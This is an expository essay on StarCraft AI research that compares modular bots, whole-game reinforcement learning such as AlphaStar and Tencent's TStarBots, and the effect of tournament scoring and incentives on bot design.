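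Ontañón and colleagues also tested whether bots adjusted their openings to their opponents. They sorted the openings in the AIIDE 2011 and 2012 replays into types known from professional play, compared each bot's choices across opponents, and found that the top three bots did not adjust at all. Skynet opened with three Gateways and Dragoons against Terran players and with two Gateways and Zealots against everyone else. The finding is probably too strong for AIUR, which in 2012 changed how often it used each mood after some games against the same opponent. The moods' openings may have been too similar for the method to distinguish.

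The bot ladder, a website where bots played each other continuously, provided similar evidence. In late 2012 a new bot called KillerBot rose to the top and stayed there for more than a month, until Ximp replaced it in January. Neither bot could adapt, but both played fixed strategies that the other bots could not counter. This supports the claim that bots were rigid, but it weakens the case for blaming the connections between modules, because a rigid bot with an unfamiliar plan could beat the other bots without better integration. The lack of integration mattered more against people, who could notice the plan and change their own.

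### Overmind's Mutalisks

Overmind, the 2010 AIIDE winner, had the best-known module of any early bot, which controlled its Mutalisks. Good human players usually keep their Mutalisks stacked on one spot so that an opponent cannot pick out the damaged ones. According to EIS Blog, the Berkeley team found that some of the stacked Mutalisks don't fire. Overmind kept its Mutalisks moving constantly, so each one did more damage. A Mutalisk loses nothing by attacking while it moves, and a program can steer a whole flock in a way that a person with a mouse cannot.

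The rest of the bot's play supported this module. According to Churchill, Overmind protected its first expansion with Zerglings and Sunken Colonies while it gathered resources for Mutalisks. The Mutalisks then circled the edge of the enemy base and killed anything undefended until the enemy was weak enough for a final attack.

After the tournament the team found that early rushes by any of the three races beat the bot easily. Its Mutalisk control was as good as before, but the bot could lose before it built any Mutalisks. In 2011 Berkeley undergraduates replaced the bot with a Terran one called Undermind, which finished seventh.

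Those who blame the connections between modules treat Overmind as the central case. Its excellent combat module needed a technology that took many resources, which the opening had to supply. The bot did not weigh the strength of its later attack against the risk of losing before it could attack.

But the same facts also fit a simpler diagnosis, that Overmind had one excellent part and one bad one. Nobody had shown that its early defence worked well on its own, and if it did not, the team needed a better defence more than a better connection between the parts. The first version of UAlbertaBot, which also relied on Mutalisks, had good combat control but lost in 2010 because of bugs in particular modules. Outsiders could not look for similar bugs in Overmind because they did not have its code.

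### EISBot

Weber studied integration for his doctorate. *Integrating Learning in a Multi-Scale Agent* (Weber, 2012) claims that a bot needs several kinds of reasoning to play at expert level. It has to react within a fraction of a second in a fight, plan minutes ahead, estimate what it cannot see, anticipate what the opponent will do, and adapt when its plan fails. His bot, EISBot, extended work that McCoy and Mateas described in *An Integrated Agent for Playing Real-Time Strategy Games*. They had divided the game according to the skills of expert players and built a specialist component for each skill.

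EISBot is built around a reactive planner, a program that keeps many goals active at once and selects actions for them as the situation changes. Weber wrote it in ABL, a language earlier used to control the characters in the interactive drama *Façade*. Other components add abilities the planner lacks. One estimates where enemy units have gone after they disappear into the fog, another uses recorded games to predict the opponent's plans, and a third forms goals by comparing the current game with stored examples.

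Robertson and Watson describe three ways in which Weber's group connected such components to the planner. The group used a shared memory, much like Nova's blackboard, where a component could record a prediction, such as the arrival of flying units. A component could also add a goal to the planner, such as building air defences, which the bot then pursued alongside its existing goals. Finally, a component could change the conditions for starting a behaviour, for instance by raising the number of units the bot needs before attacking, so that the army stays at home while the defences go up. With the last two methods, unlike with a blackboard, a prediction can change what the bot does without another module having to look it up.

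Weber, Mateas and Jhala, in *Applying Goal-Driven Autonomy to StarCraft*, used this structure to handle unexpected events. They separated the choice of goals from the code that carries them out. The bot forms a new goal when events contradict its expectations about the game. A bot that expects a ground attack and sees a flyer can start on air defences while its workers and soldiers continue with their current jobs. With a fixed script, the programmer would have had to foresee the flyer at that point in the build order.

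Weber judged EISBot to be at the level of a competitive amateur. It finished fifth of 13 at AIIDE 2011, winning 60.6 per cent of its games. That was a respectable result but did not prove the theory, since Skynet won the same tournament with a scripted build order and simple priorities. The comparison is somewhat unfair to EISBot, because Weber had it observe and act at the same level of detail as a human player, without some of the advantages other bots had.

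It is also hard to tell how much the integration contributed. An early version of EISBot played one fixed Protoss rush, in which its ranged units attacked and then backed away. It won more than 30 per cent of 40 games against people on iCCup, according to Expressive Intelligence Studio's *EISBot Shows Potential Versus Human Players* (2010). Some of EISBot's strength against amateurs therefore came from a good opening and fast unit control. To measure what the integration added, one would have to run the final bot with the same components but with the connections between them switched off.

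### Integration or strategy

One could object that "integration" is only another name for the unsolved problem of strategy. Whether to spend 400 minerals on a base or on Zealots is a strategic question, because it depends on which is more likely to win the game. Even a crude program could divide the minerals correctly if it had a good answer, but without one, a blackboard, a market or a commander only changes how the bot reaches a poor decision. Buro and Churchill wrote in 2012 that high-level strategy, the most important aspect of any RTS game, "still evades AI solutions". After his match against Skynet, Vinyals thought its economy was good and its unit control generally good, but its strategic decisions were bad, and he noted its lack of scouting and prediction.

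Much of this objection is right. The weights in BroodwarBotQ's market and the priorities in AIUR's Spend Manager are strategic judgements, which no arrangement of modules can supply. The bots' worst failures against people, such as continuing a plan that the opponent had already countered, are also failures of strategy, however they are described.

Ontañón and colleagues nevertheless list the two problems separately. Adapting to an opponent means observing what the opponent does and finding a plan that beats it. Integration means connecting high-level decisions with low-level ones. A bot can fail at either alone. In its first game against Vinyals, Skynet chose the right strategy and nearly won, but then wasted its advantage by sending its Zealots into the fight one by one. A better strategy module would have ordered the same attack. Information also has to pass from the low level to the high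 level. Even a perfect strategy module would choose badly if the combat module could not report that the army was about to lose, or if the scouting module's report arrived after the bot had spent its money.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by having a strong player choose the bot's plan throughout the game while its modules did everything else. Good results would show that strategy had been the missing part, and poor results would point to the modules or the connections between them. Ontañón and colleagues report no such experiment. The closest work in their survey is QUORUM, a bot by Young and Hawes that used an evolutionary algorithm to set the priorities of its high-level tasks and did better than with fixed priorities. That suggests a bot can improve by resolving conflicts between its tasks better, even if it carries out each task no better than before. But a list of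 priorities that puts defence ahead of expansion is already a simple strategy, so the result fits both explanations.

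## The view that the game should be learned as a whole

Poor integration and poor strategy are both diagnoses of a bot built from modules. Some researchers blamed the division into modules itself. A programmer who splits the game this way has to decide in advance what information the modules will share, and the bot misses any connection the programmer overlooks. These researchers wanted one system to learn from complete games, with winning as its goal.

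Oriol Vinyals, Overmind's practice opponent in 2010, was among them. He told Scientific American that he had begun to consider machine learning for the whole task then, "but it was just too early". He joined DeepMind in 2016 and later co-led its StarCraft II project, AlphaStar. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's January announcement of the program, reports that the best earlier results had depended on hand-crafted parts, restricted rules, superhuman abilities or simplified maps. Dan Klein, a Berkeley computer scientist who had also worked on StarCraft, told Fortune that AI programs had usually tackled one kind of difficulty, such as uncertainty or modelling an opponent, whereas StarCraft combines them all.

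Suppose a single neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, receives everything a player can see and gives every order. Training makes the choices that led to wins more likely and those that led to losses less likely. Nobody has to decide how many Zealots a new base is worth, because training favours whichever purchase wins more games. If chasing a Zergling for several minutes loses games, training makes the chase less likely, even if no programmer has thought of it. But a single win or loss gives very little information about which of several thousand choices caused it.

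### Mini-games and the full game in 2017

Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, introduced the StarCraft II Learning Environment, which DeepMind and Blizzard built for training programs on the sequel to Brood War. They knew of no earlier attempt to learn a full RTS game with a single system. Their programs received coarse maps of the area on screen and of the whole battlefield, showing features such as terrain height and unit health. The programs acted about 180 times a minute, using about 300 functions that imitate a player's clicks and key presses.

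The environment included seven mini-games, each of which isolates one element of play and awards points for it straight away. Vinyals and colleagues trained programs on these with reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards. The network gives each possible action a probability and also predicts how many points are still to come. After acting, it changes its numbers in proportion to

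(G − v) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here G is the reward that followed, v is the reward the network had predicted, and π(a | s) is the probability it gave to action a in situation s. ∇ gives the direction of change that makes the action more probable. An action therefore becomes more likely if it turns out better than predicted and less likely if it turns out worse.

They tried three network designs and trained each one 100 times, for 600 million steps per run. The table gives average scores. The novice was a game tester at DeepMind, and the other player was in Grandmaster, the top league on StarCraft II's official ladder.

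| Mini-game | Random actions | Best trained program | Novice | Grandmaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a marine to a beacon | 1 | 26 | 26 | 28 |
| Collect mineral shards with two marines | 17 | 104 | 133 | 177 |
| Find and kill Zerglings | 4 | 49 | 46 | 61 |
| Fight Roaches (Zerg ground units) | 1 | 101 | 41 | 215 |
| Fight Zerglings and Banelings (exploding Zerg units) | 23 | 96 | 729 | 727 |
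| Gather minerals and gas | 12 | 3,978 | 6,880 | 7,566 |
| Build marines | under 1 | 6 | 138 | 133 |

The programs matched or beat the novice in three tasks, all of which begin with the necessary units already on the map. They did worst at building marines, which first requires workers, supply depots and barracks, even though the mini-game allowed only the actions needed for the task. A program that generated random networks and kept the best one scored 8, slightly more than any of the trained programs.

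A year later, *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reported a better network that outscored the Grandmaster player in four of the seven mini-games, but the full game was still far out of reach.

In the full game, the 2017 programs played Terran against the easiest built-in computer opponent, on a map from professional play, and never won. When rewarded only for the result, the most successful program learned to use the Terran ability to lift buildings and move them out of range, and some games therefore ended in a draw after 30 minutes. When rewarded for the game's running score, most programs left their first workers mining and built nothing. That score rises with every mineral gathered, but not when the minerals are spent on a soldier. A program that takes a worker away to build a barracks therefore loses points at once, and benefits only if it later learns to use the barracks.

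A program that takes 180 actions a minute takes 5,400 actions in a 30-minute game and gets one result to learn from. To win by chance, it has to find a long sequence of useful actions. If it had a one-in-ten chance of getting each of eight necessary steps right, it would complete all eight about once in 100 million attempts. In the mini-games, by contrast, a marine that reaches a beacon earns a point within seconds, so random play produces successes to learn from.

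*On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) also attributes the difficulty to the interface, because a program has to recognise units from image-like maps and act with single mouse clicks. The interface made learning harder, but the mini-games used it too, so it cannot by itself explain why the programs could play them but not the full game. In 2017, Vinyals and colleagues called the mini-games "unit tests" that a program should pass easily to have any chance at the full game, but passing them was not meant to be enough.

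The researchers had more success with imitation. They trained a network on 800,000 recorded games to predict the human player's next action, then let it play. It built armies in the full game, and it built more marines than the programs they had trained specifically for that task. The recorded games contained the long sequences of useful actions that trial and error had failed to find.

### AlphaStar's imitation and reinforcement stages

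AlphaStar's training began with imitation. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes the finished system, which has one network for each race. The network receives a list of visible units and an overview map, and chooses an action, the units to carry it out, a target and when to look at the game next. This gives about 10^26 possible choices at each step. The network also has a memory, so it did not need the separate code that Brood War bot programmers write to track enemy units that disappear into the fog.

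DeepMind trained the networks on 971,000 replays by players in the top 22 per cent, and then on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. The networks also received a summary of each player's strategy, including the first 20 buildings and units, so they learned many openings instead of one average one. After this stage alone, they ranked above 84 per cent of human players. The best of the 2017 programs, which had learned without human games, had not beaten the easiest built-in opponent.

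The second stage was reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. During training, but not in AlphaStar's matches, the part of the network that predicts the result also received information about the opponent's side of the game, which made its predictions more reliable. In a test against fixed opponents, programs trained with this information won 82 per cent of games, compared with 22 per cent for programs trained without it.

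Reinforcement learning alone tends to narrow a program's play. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a program that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries air units, it handles them badly at first and loses more games, so training steers it back to ground units before it can learn to use air units well. The researchers countered this by penalising the networks for straying too far from how humans play and, in some games, rewarding them for following an opening from a human replay.

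They measured the effect of human games in a smaller experiment with one map and one match-up. On the rating scale they used, a program that never acts scores 0.

| Program | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human games | 149 |
| Easiest built-in opponent | 418 |
| Strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
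| The same, with a penalty for straying from human habits | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human openings | 1,540 |

Reinforcement learning improved the program little until the researchers also kept its play close to that of humans. Without human games, the program remained weaker than the easiest built-in opponent.

### The league

A program can improve at StarCraft by playing against itself, but it may also end up back where it started. Rushing, expanding and defending counter one another like rock, paper and scissors, so a program that always learns to beat its latest version can cycle through all three. It can also forget how to beat opponents it no longer meets. In DeepMind's tests, plain self-play produced a program rated almost as high as those trained with better methods, but it lost more often to its own earlier versions.

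DeepMind therefore kept frozen copies of earlier programs and matched the current one mainly against those it found hardest. The chance of meeting an opponent was proportional to (1 − win rate)^p, where p controls how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. Suppose a program beats opponents A, B and C in 90, 50 and 20 per cent of games, and p is 2. It then plays about 1 per cent of its games against A, 28 per cent against B and 71 per cent against C. With equal chances, it would play a third of its games against A, though it has little left to learn from that opponent.

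Three kinds of program trained together in what DeepMind called the league. The main agents, one for each race, trained to beat every program in the league. The main exploiters played against the main agents to find their weaknesses, even if the strategies they found would have failed against other opponents. The league exploiters looked for strategies that no program in the league could beat. When an exploiter won more than 70 per cent of its games, DeepMind added a frozen copy to the league and often returned the exploiter to the imitation stage to look for new strategies. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the October article reporting the results, compares exploiters to friends who help a player train by exposing the player's flaws.

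The league grew to almost 900 frozen players. Vinyals and colleagues found about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among the main agents. The main agents had therefore largely stopped cycling between strategies. In the smaller experiment, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

The human players Bakuryu and Djem5 beat Brood War bots by finding and exploiting their habits, which the bots' programmers could fix only after the defeat. In AlphaStar's league, exploiter agents searched for such habits throughout training, and the main agents had to correct them to keep winning.

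### Limits and computing cost

The final AlphaStar saw most details only inside a movable camera view, as a person does. It could take at most 22 actions in five seconds, and moving the camera counted as one. It reacted about 110 milliseconds after receiving information, and it chose how long to wait before observing the game again, averaging 370 milliseconds. Dario Wünsch, a professional player known as TLO and a co-author of the paper, approved these limits.

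In the smaller experiment, raising the limit on actions lowered the program's rating. Vinyals and colleagues suspect that a faster program spends its training refining its control of fights instead of learning different strategies. If so, extra speed can hinder learning the whole game as well as hide poor strategy.

The league trained for 44 days on 384 tensor processing units, Google's chips for machine learning. Its 12 learning programs each played 16,000 games at a time, or 192,000 in total. Once trained, a program could run on one consumer graphics card.

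### The results of 2019

The first matches took place in December 2018, and DeepMind announced them in January 2019. AlphaStar beat TLO 5–0 and then beat Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), one of the world's strongest players, by the same score. All ten games were Protoss against Protoss on one map, although TLO normally played Zerg. This earlier version did not use a camera and saw details of all visible units at once. DeepMind used a different program from the league for each game, so neither player could learn one opponent's habits during a series.

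Fortune later reported that this version combined separate networks for different aspects of the game, which would make it partly modular, but DeepMind's account describes a single network.

MaNa won a later game, played live in January, against a prototype that used a camera. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) notes that critics had attributed AlphaStar's earlier victories mainly to its control of many units at once. DeepMind credited better decisions, because the camera version had nearly the same rating in its internal tests as the version without one. MaNa's win is weak evidence against DeepMind's explanation, since it was one game and the prototype had trained for only seven days.

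The later test was much stronger. In the summer of 2019, AlphaStar played on the official European ladder under the final limits, with all three races and against whatever opponents the matchmaking system chose. The players had agreed to take part but did not know which opponent was AlphaStar. The final version won 61 of 90 games. Its ratings of 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg put it in Grandmaster league with every race and above 99.8 per cent of about 90,000 ranked players.

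With 30 games per race, each rating is uncertain by about 250 points either way. The highest is close to TLO's own rating of 6,334, which DeepMind calculated by the same method. AlphaStar had therefore reached the level of some professionals, whereas Song, Bakuryu and Djem5 had easily beaten the Brood War bots.

Two conditions limited the test. AlphaStar played on four of the seven maps in use, because Blizzard had recently changed the selection. DeepMind also had to interrupt the trial of an intermediate version after 50 games, because some players had noticed three accounts with identical numbers of games and worked out who was behind them. It then switched accounts regularly to keep the test anonymous, which meant that few people could play AlphaStar repeatedly and learn to beat it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the ladder results do not directly measure how well AlphaStar would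 do against people who played it repeatedly.

### What AlphaStar leaves open

AlphaStar never entered AIIDE or CIG, and it played StarCraft II rather than Brood War. Training games were harder to get for Brood War. Synnaeve and Bessière had less than a hundredth as many replays for their Brood War model as DeepMind had for AlphaStar, and in 2017 Vinyals and colleagues noted that Brood War had no central source of replays like StarCraft II's ladder. The competition format would also have been difficult, because an opponent that found one reliable counter could use it for the rest of a long series. DeepMind could answer that its exploiter agents had already spent weeks searching for such counters, but nobody has tested AlphaStar in such a series.

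People could still beat AlphaStar on the ladder too, and won 29 of its last 90 games. MaNa said he could still spot some of its weaknesses, and Vinyals estimated that 50 to 100 players worldwide could defeat it. Churchill told Scientific American that AlphaStar was the strongest program for any StarCraft game, but was vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before and nowhere near a world champion. These limits are evidence that the game wasn't solved, but they are much weaker evidence in favor of the modular bots, which strong amateurs could beat.

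The dependence on human games is a more serious objection. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) stresses that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level only when it started from human demonstrations, and in the smaller experiment it was weak without them. The summaries that kept its play varied consisted of openings and units, and DeepMind said that choosing them required knowledge of the game. Human concepts such as the build order therefore still shaped the training, but DeepMind used them as examples and rewards, not as fixed instructions, and did not give AlphaStar an opening to follow in the ladder games.

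AlphaStar also differed from earlier programs in computing power, replays and team size, among other things. DeepMind tested the effect of removing many components but did not publish a comparison with separately trained modules that had the same resources. AlphaStar's result therefore shows that a program can reach professional level without hand-made modules, but not that such modules were what held the Brood War bots back.

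### Tencent's two programs

*TSTARBOTS* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2018), from the Chinese company Tencent, is an earlier comparison of learned and hand-written play. It presents two StarCraft II bots built for games between Zerg players on a single map. Both could beat every level of the built-in AI, including three levels that cheat by seeing the whole map or gathering extra resources.

TStarBot1 used reinforcement learning to choose among 165 hand-written actions rather than individual clicks. These included "build a Roach Warren" (the building that makes Roaches available) and "attack one zone from another". The network chose only the next action, and hand-written code then picked a worker, chose a building site and controlled each soldier. The network made a choice about once every two seconds, which reduced a game to between 300 and 1,200 decisions.

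Sun and colleagues argue that much of StarCraft is not worth learning by trial and error. The timing of a Roach Warren can affect the whole game, but almost any worker can build it and its exact position rarely matters. A person learns from one line of text that the building must come before the first Roach, but a program without this rule has to discover it from wins and losses. With such knowledge built in, their bot learned in one to two days on a single graphics card and 3,840 processors. DeepMind's 2017 programs had never won on the same map, though they played Terran and used a more demanding interface.

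TStarBot2 used rules throughout, with no machine learning. It divided the rules among modules for strategy, production, combat, scouting and resources, which exchanged information through a blackboard. The design was modelled on UAlbertaBot.

| Opponent | TStarBot1 (learned) | TStarBot2 (hand-written) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest built-in level without cheating | 90 per cent | 99 per cent |
| Strongest cheating level | 81 per cent | 90 per cent |
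| People in the Platinum and Diamond leagues | 2 wins in 11 games | 2 wins in 9 games |

TStarBot2, the hand-written bot, did slightly better against the built-in opponents, and the two bots did about equally badly against people. Beating the built-in opponents is therefore weak evidence for whole-game learning, since a modular bot did it too. But when the bots played each other, TStarBot1, the learned bot, always won. It had learned a Zergling rush, and TStarBot2 had no rule for defending against one. People beat TStarBot1 consistently, however, once they noticed that it tended to rush.

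The Tencent researchers attributed this partly to training against built-in opponents that used few strategies. AlphaStar's league addressed that problem directly. AlphaStar also chose its own units and targets, without Tencent's hand-written actions, and played at a far higher level. But the hand-written actions had made learning possible with a small fraction of AlphaStar's resources, so dividing the game was a practical way to save effort even for researchers who wanted a program to learn its strategy.

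### Learning whole games since AlphaStar

Tencent's next system also used a training league. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an open-source program that combines AlphaStar's main techniques with a smaller network, new kinds of league member and rules that guide its learning. Its strength against people is hard to compare with AlphaStar's, because the developers had no permission to run it on the official ladder and so could not place it in one of the ladder's leagues.

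Others tried to improve the league or reduce the computation it requires. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that training three kinds of program greatly increases the computation needed, and lists studies from 2020, 2021 and 2024 that improved the procedure. Yet recent surveys, including *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) and *Learning to Play* (2026), still present AlphaStar as the main achievement in StarCraft II.

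A result from a simpler game suggests that some of AlphaStar's training methods may be unnecessary. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for Generals.io, an online strategy game in which, as in StarCraft, players act in real time and cannot see the whole map. Training took seven days on four graphics cards. The program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and led the public ladder in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial. Straka and Schmid write in another abstract of the work that they dropped both the imitation of human games and the population of different opponents.

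This answers part of the objection about cost and human data, since a program learned a real-time game with hidden information from its own games alone. But Generals.io has far fewer unit types and no comparable technology tree. StarCraft's long chains of prerequisites were one of the main reasons for using human games, so the same method might still fail there.

Most work on learning in Brood War has kept the game divided into parts. Facebook's TorchCraftAI, for example, is a modular framework in which developers can train some of the modules. *NeuroPAL* (2025) still contrasts Brood War with the breakthroughs in StarCraft II, and its own method learns only macromanagement. It attributes the difference to Brood War's more restrictive unit controls and lack of structured information about the game state. The second reason is doubtful, because BWAPI supplies exact unit data.

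The closest counterpart to AlphaStar in Brood War is *Pluto*, a bot released as a test version in 2026. According to its project page, a single network trained by self-play controls both the economy and the army, can play all three races, and makes a decision every six frames, or about four times a second. Pluto keeps one older component, a separate formula for selecting strategies. The account that published it has the same name as tscmoo, the bot that won AIIDE in 2015.

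Pluto applies whole-game learning to Brood War, but it is not yet clear how well this works. Its developer has published no win rates against the leading bots and no games against people of known rank. Pluto also needs an Nvidia graphics card, which tournament machines may not have.

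## The view that incentives and effort explain the gap

Bot authors had limited time, whether they wrote modules or trained networks, and most wanted to win a particular competition. Some people attribute the gap to these circumstances rather than to the bots' design. No single paper sets out the whole argument, but parts of it appear in organisers' reports and in bot authors' comments on their own work.

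In its strongest form, the argument is that a bot rose in the ranking only by beating other bots, since exhibition matches against people did not count. Teaching a bot to notice that a person was exploiting it might take a month and would gain almost nothing, because hardly any bots exploited their opponents in that way. A month spent on a rush that most rivals could not stop might win the tournament. Bot authors were mainly students and hobbyists, and nobody was paying them for the much longer work of beating professionals. If this is right, the gap mostly reflects what people worked on, and it is weak evidence about whether modules can be joined well or the game has to be learned as a whole.

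The competitions' stated aims partly fit this account. AIIDE's 2026 call lists two goals, providing a testbed for real-time AI and promoting research on game AI, and does not mention human-level play. But Farooq and colleagues, who organised CIG, subtitled their report "A Step Toward Human-Level AI for Real-Time Strategy Games", so some organisers did want bots to beat people.

### What an average win rate rewards

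AIIDE ranked bots by overall win rate and held no playoffs, so a bot could rank above another that beat it in direct matches. The invented table below shows an example, with each row giving one bot's win rate, in per cent, against the others.

| Bot | Rusher | Builder | All-rounder | Weak A | Weak B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rusher | – | 50 | 45 | 98 | 98 | 73 |
| Builder | 50 | – | 45 | 94 | 94 | 71 |
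| All-rounder | 55 | 55 | – | 67 | 67 | 61 |
| Weak A | 2 | 6 | 33 | – | 50 | 23 |
| Weak B | 2 | 6 | 33 | 50 | – | 23 |

The All-rounder wins most of its games against every opponent, but it finishes third because it loses a third of its games against the weak bots. The Rusher finishes first, even though it loses most of its games against the All-rounder.

In a large field, an author can often gain more by beating weak bots more reliably than by catching up with the best. With 22 bots, a bot that improves its win rate by 20 percentage points against each of its three strongest rivals raises its average by about 3 points and lowers each rival's by about 1. Improving by 10 points against each of the twelve weakest bots raises its average by nearly 6.

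UAlbertaBot was in the All-rounder's position in 2015, when it came fourth. Overkill came third with ten more wins out of about 1,890 games, according to the AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition. In *what Overkill learned*, Jay Scott added up the records that Overkill had saved during the tournament. Overkill had won only 23 per cent of 91 recorded games against UAlbertaBot, 20 per cent against tscmoo and 39 per cent against ZZZKBot, the three bots closest to it in the ranking. It came third because it beat the next four 73 to 88 per cent of the time.

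ZZZKBot came second that year with its Zergling rush, which it began as soon as it had 200 minerals for a spawning pool. A bot usually has to defend against such an early attack with its workers, and few authors had written code for that. ZZZKBot's games averaged six and a half minutes, less than half the tournament average. Farooq and colleagues describe ZZZKBot as a pure script "with no AI involved" and conclude that surprise strongly affected results, because bots could not work out how to counter an attack their authors had not foreseen.

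The organisers of AIIDE doubted that the rush would do so well again now that everyone knew about it. Martin Rooijackers, who wrote LetaBot, predicted in an interview for Rock Paper Shotgun's *StarCraft* that no bot that attacked from a single base would reach the top three again. ZZZKBot came second at AIIDE in 2016 and won both AIIDE and CIG in 2017. By then its author, Chris Coxe, had given it four rushes and a way to choose among them based on earlier games. In the slides *2017 Starcraft AI Competition Report and Results* (Churchill and Kelly, 2017), Coxe calls it "a cheesy N-trick pony" that never expands, and says its only strength was that many bots were vulnerable to such attacks.

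ZZZKBot's success shows that the ranking rewarded narrow play, but it also raises a problem for the argument from incentives. From 2015, every author had a strong reason to defend against early Zerg rushes and could read ZZZKBot's published code. Two years later, many bots still could not stop these rushes reliably. Since the incentive was already there, their authors may have lacked time or found the defence hard to program.

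### Cycles and bots built to beat one rival

At AIIDE 2011, Skynet usually beat UAlbertaBot, UAlbertaBot nearly always beat AIUR, and AIUR usually beat Skynet. If they had been the only entrants, Skynet would have won 37 of its 60 games, UAlbertaBot 33 and AIUR 20. If only the winner of each pairing had counted, all three would have tied.

When bot A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, the ranking depends on which other bots enter. Churchill gave this as one reason for UAlbertaBot's victory at AIIDE in 2013. AdjutantBot, which usually beat UAlbertaBot, did not enter. Ximp did, and UAlbertaBot won 196 of 200 games against it, while Skynet won only 92. Without Ximp's games, UAlbertaBot's lead over Skynet shrinks from about ten percentage points to under three.

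Authors could also prepare for particular rivals, because bots entered under their own names. In 2013 UAlbertaBot attacked with Dark Templars, hard-to-see Protoss fighters, whenever its opponent was called "Skynet". Churchill compared this to the way human players study their opponents before a tournament. The tactic helped UAlbertaBot win 113 of 200 games against Skynet, though Churchill did not think it decided the tournament.

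Xelnaga, a modified version of AIUR, relied on the same attack much more heavily. TU Dortmund's *10 Bots* (2011), the results page for that year's CIG, credits Xelnaga to Ho-Chul Cho and Kyung-Joong Kim. In 2012, Xelnaga often beat Skynet, apparently by killing its workers, but finished only sixth. Churchill and colleagues conclude that designing a bot to beat one top rival restricts its strategy so much that it often fails against other opponents.

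Even the advantage over Skynet did not last. At AIIDE in 2013, Xelnaga won only 17 of 200 games against Skynet and 61 of 200 against AIUR. It started well but got worse as the tournament went on, and Churchill thought this might be because its opponents were learning. A plan aimed at one rival was useful to UAlbertaBot because it could also beat most of the other bots without that plan.

### Learning between games in 2017

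Long tournaments reward bots that remember their opponents. Iron, by the French software developer Igor Dimitrijevic, had won AIIDE in 2016 and led for most of the 2017 event. It used the same build order in every game and tried to react to what its opponent built, but it stored no information between games. ZZZKBot and Dan Gant's PurpleWave chose their strategies from the results of earlier games. Čertický and colleagues show that Iron's win rate slowly fell while those of the other two rose, until both overtook it around round 85 of 110.

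ZZZKBot finished with 83.11 per cent, PurpleWave with 82.35 and Iron with 81.52. If ZZZKBot and Iron were level after 85 rounds, ZZZKBot's win rate over the last 25 must have been about 7 percentage points higher than Iron's. Iron would have won an 80-round tournament with the same bots. The AIIDE organisers found that the top two bots of 2015 would have swapped places if the event had stopped after the same number of games as the previous year's.

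This kind of learning is much less useful against people. In 2013 AIUR tried each of its five moods twice on each of three map sizes, so it played 30 games against an opponent before it began to favour the moods that worked. A best-of-seven match ends long before that, and the person may have found several of the bot's habits by then. Memory can still help in a short series between bots. In the 2017/18 student tournament, Facebook's CherryPi lost 0–3 to KillerBot and later beat it 4–2 in the final. Čertický and colleagues attribute the reversal to experience from their earlier games.

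Learning also gave authors a reason to make their bots less predictable from one game to the next. Scott reworked Steamhammer's learning before AIIDE 2018 to "better bamboozle opponents that tried to learn its patterns", as he writes in *AIIDE 2018 what Steamhammer learned*. The competition therefore rewarded some of the unpredictability a bot needs against people. But a bot that varied its opening in every game could still repeat the same mistake in all of them, such as chasing a Zergling around the map.

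### Attempts to change the scoring

In 2016 the CIG organisers tried to make wins over weak bots count for less. They split the entrants at random into two groups, and the top half of each group went on to a final round robin. Before the final, they deleted everything the bots had learned. Čertický and colleagues say the idea of a qualifying stage came from a car-racing competition. In the invented table, a final among the top three would have put the All-rounder first, with 55 per cent against 47.5 for each of the others.

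The organisers returned to a single group in 2017. Entrants had not seemed to change their strategies for the multi-group format, and it had made little difference to the final results. For later years, the organisers considered the Swiss system, which pairs players with similar scores.

The trial is weak evidence that scoring mattered less than the argument from incentives implies. It lasted one year, and the final still used the average win rate against other bots. Many authors also sent nearly the same bot to CIG and AIIDE, which had not changed its scoring, so a bot adapted to CIG's format might have done worse at AIIDE.

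Ten years later Gant, who wrote PurpleWave, returned to the problem in *COG & AIIDE StarCraft Tournament Proposal* (dgant 2026). He wanted the tournaments to move bots towards beating top human players. For CoG, the successor to CIG, he proposed ranking bots by the number of opponents they beat overall, so that a bot that won 51 per cent of its games against every opponent would come first. He hoped this would discourage "seal clubbing", the use of strategies for crushing weak bots, and encourage authors to work on beating strong ones. For AIIDE he proposed replacing each bot's name with a random one, so that authors could not prepare for particular rivals.

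UAlbertaBot would have won in 2015 under Gant's scoring. But the rule does not settle a circle like the one in 2011, for which Gant suggested using the win rate among the tied bots. It also makes close pairings depend heavily on luck, since a bot that would win 51 per cent of games in the long run has only a slightly better than even chance of finishing ahead over 90 games. Neither competition appears to have adopted the proposal, so nobody knows how bot authors would have responded to it.

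### The people who built bots

Of the 28 AIIDE entrants in 2017, 15 were listed as independent, 12 came from universities or research laboratories, and one was from Facebook. One of the entries listed as independent, cpac, actually came from a team of 13 at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Even so, independent software developers wrote all of the top three bots. One of them, Gant, had begun PurpleWave only in January of that year.

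The rewards were small. Blizzard supplied prizes for AIIDE. Student winners at SSCAIT received certificates and, in 2012 and 2013, some money the organisers had crowdfunded. Many students took part for their studies. Čertický's course in Bratislava required a bot, and LetaBot was part of Rooijackers's master's thesis. These students had a reason to finish a working bot by a deadline, but not necessarily to keep improving it for years.

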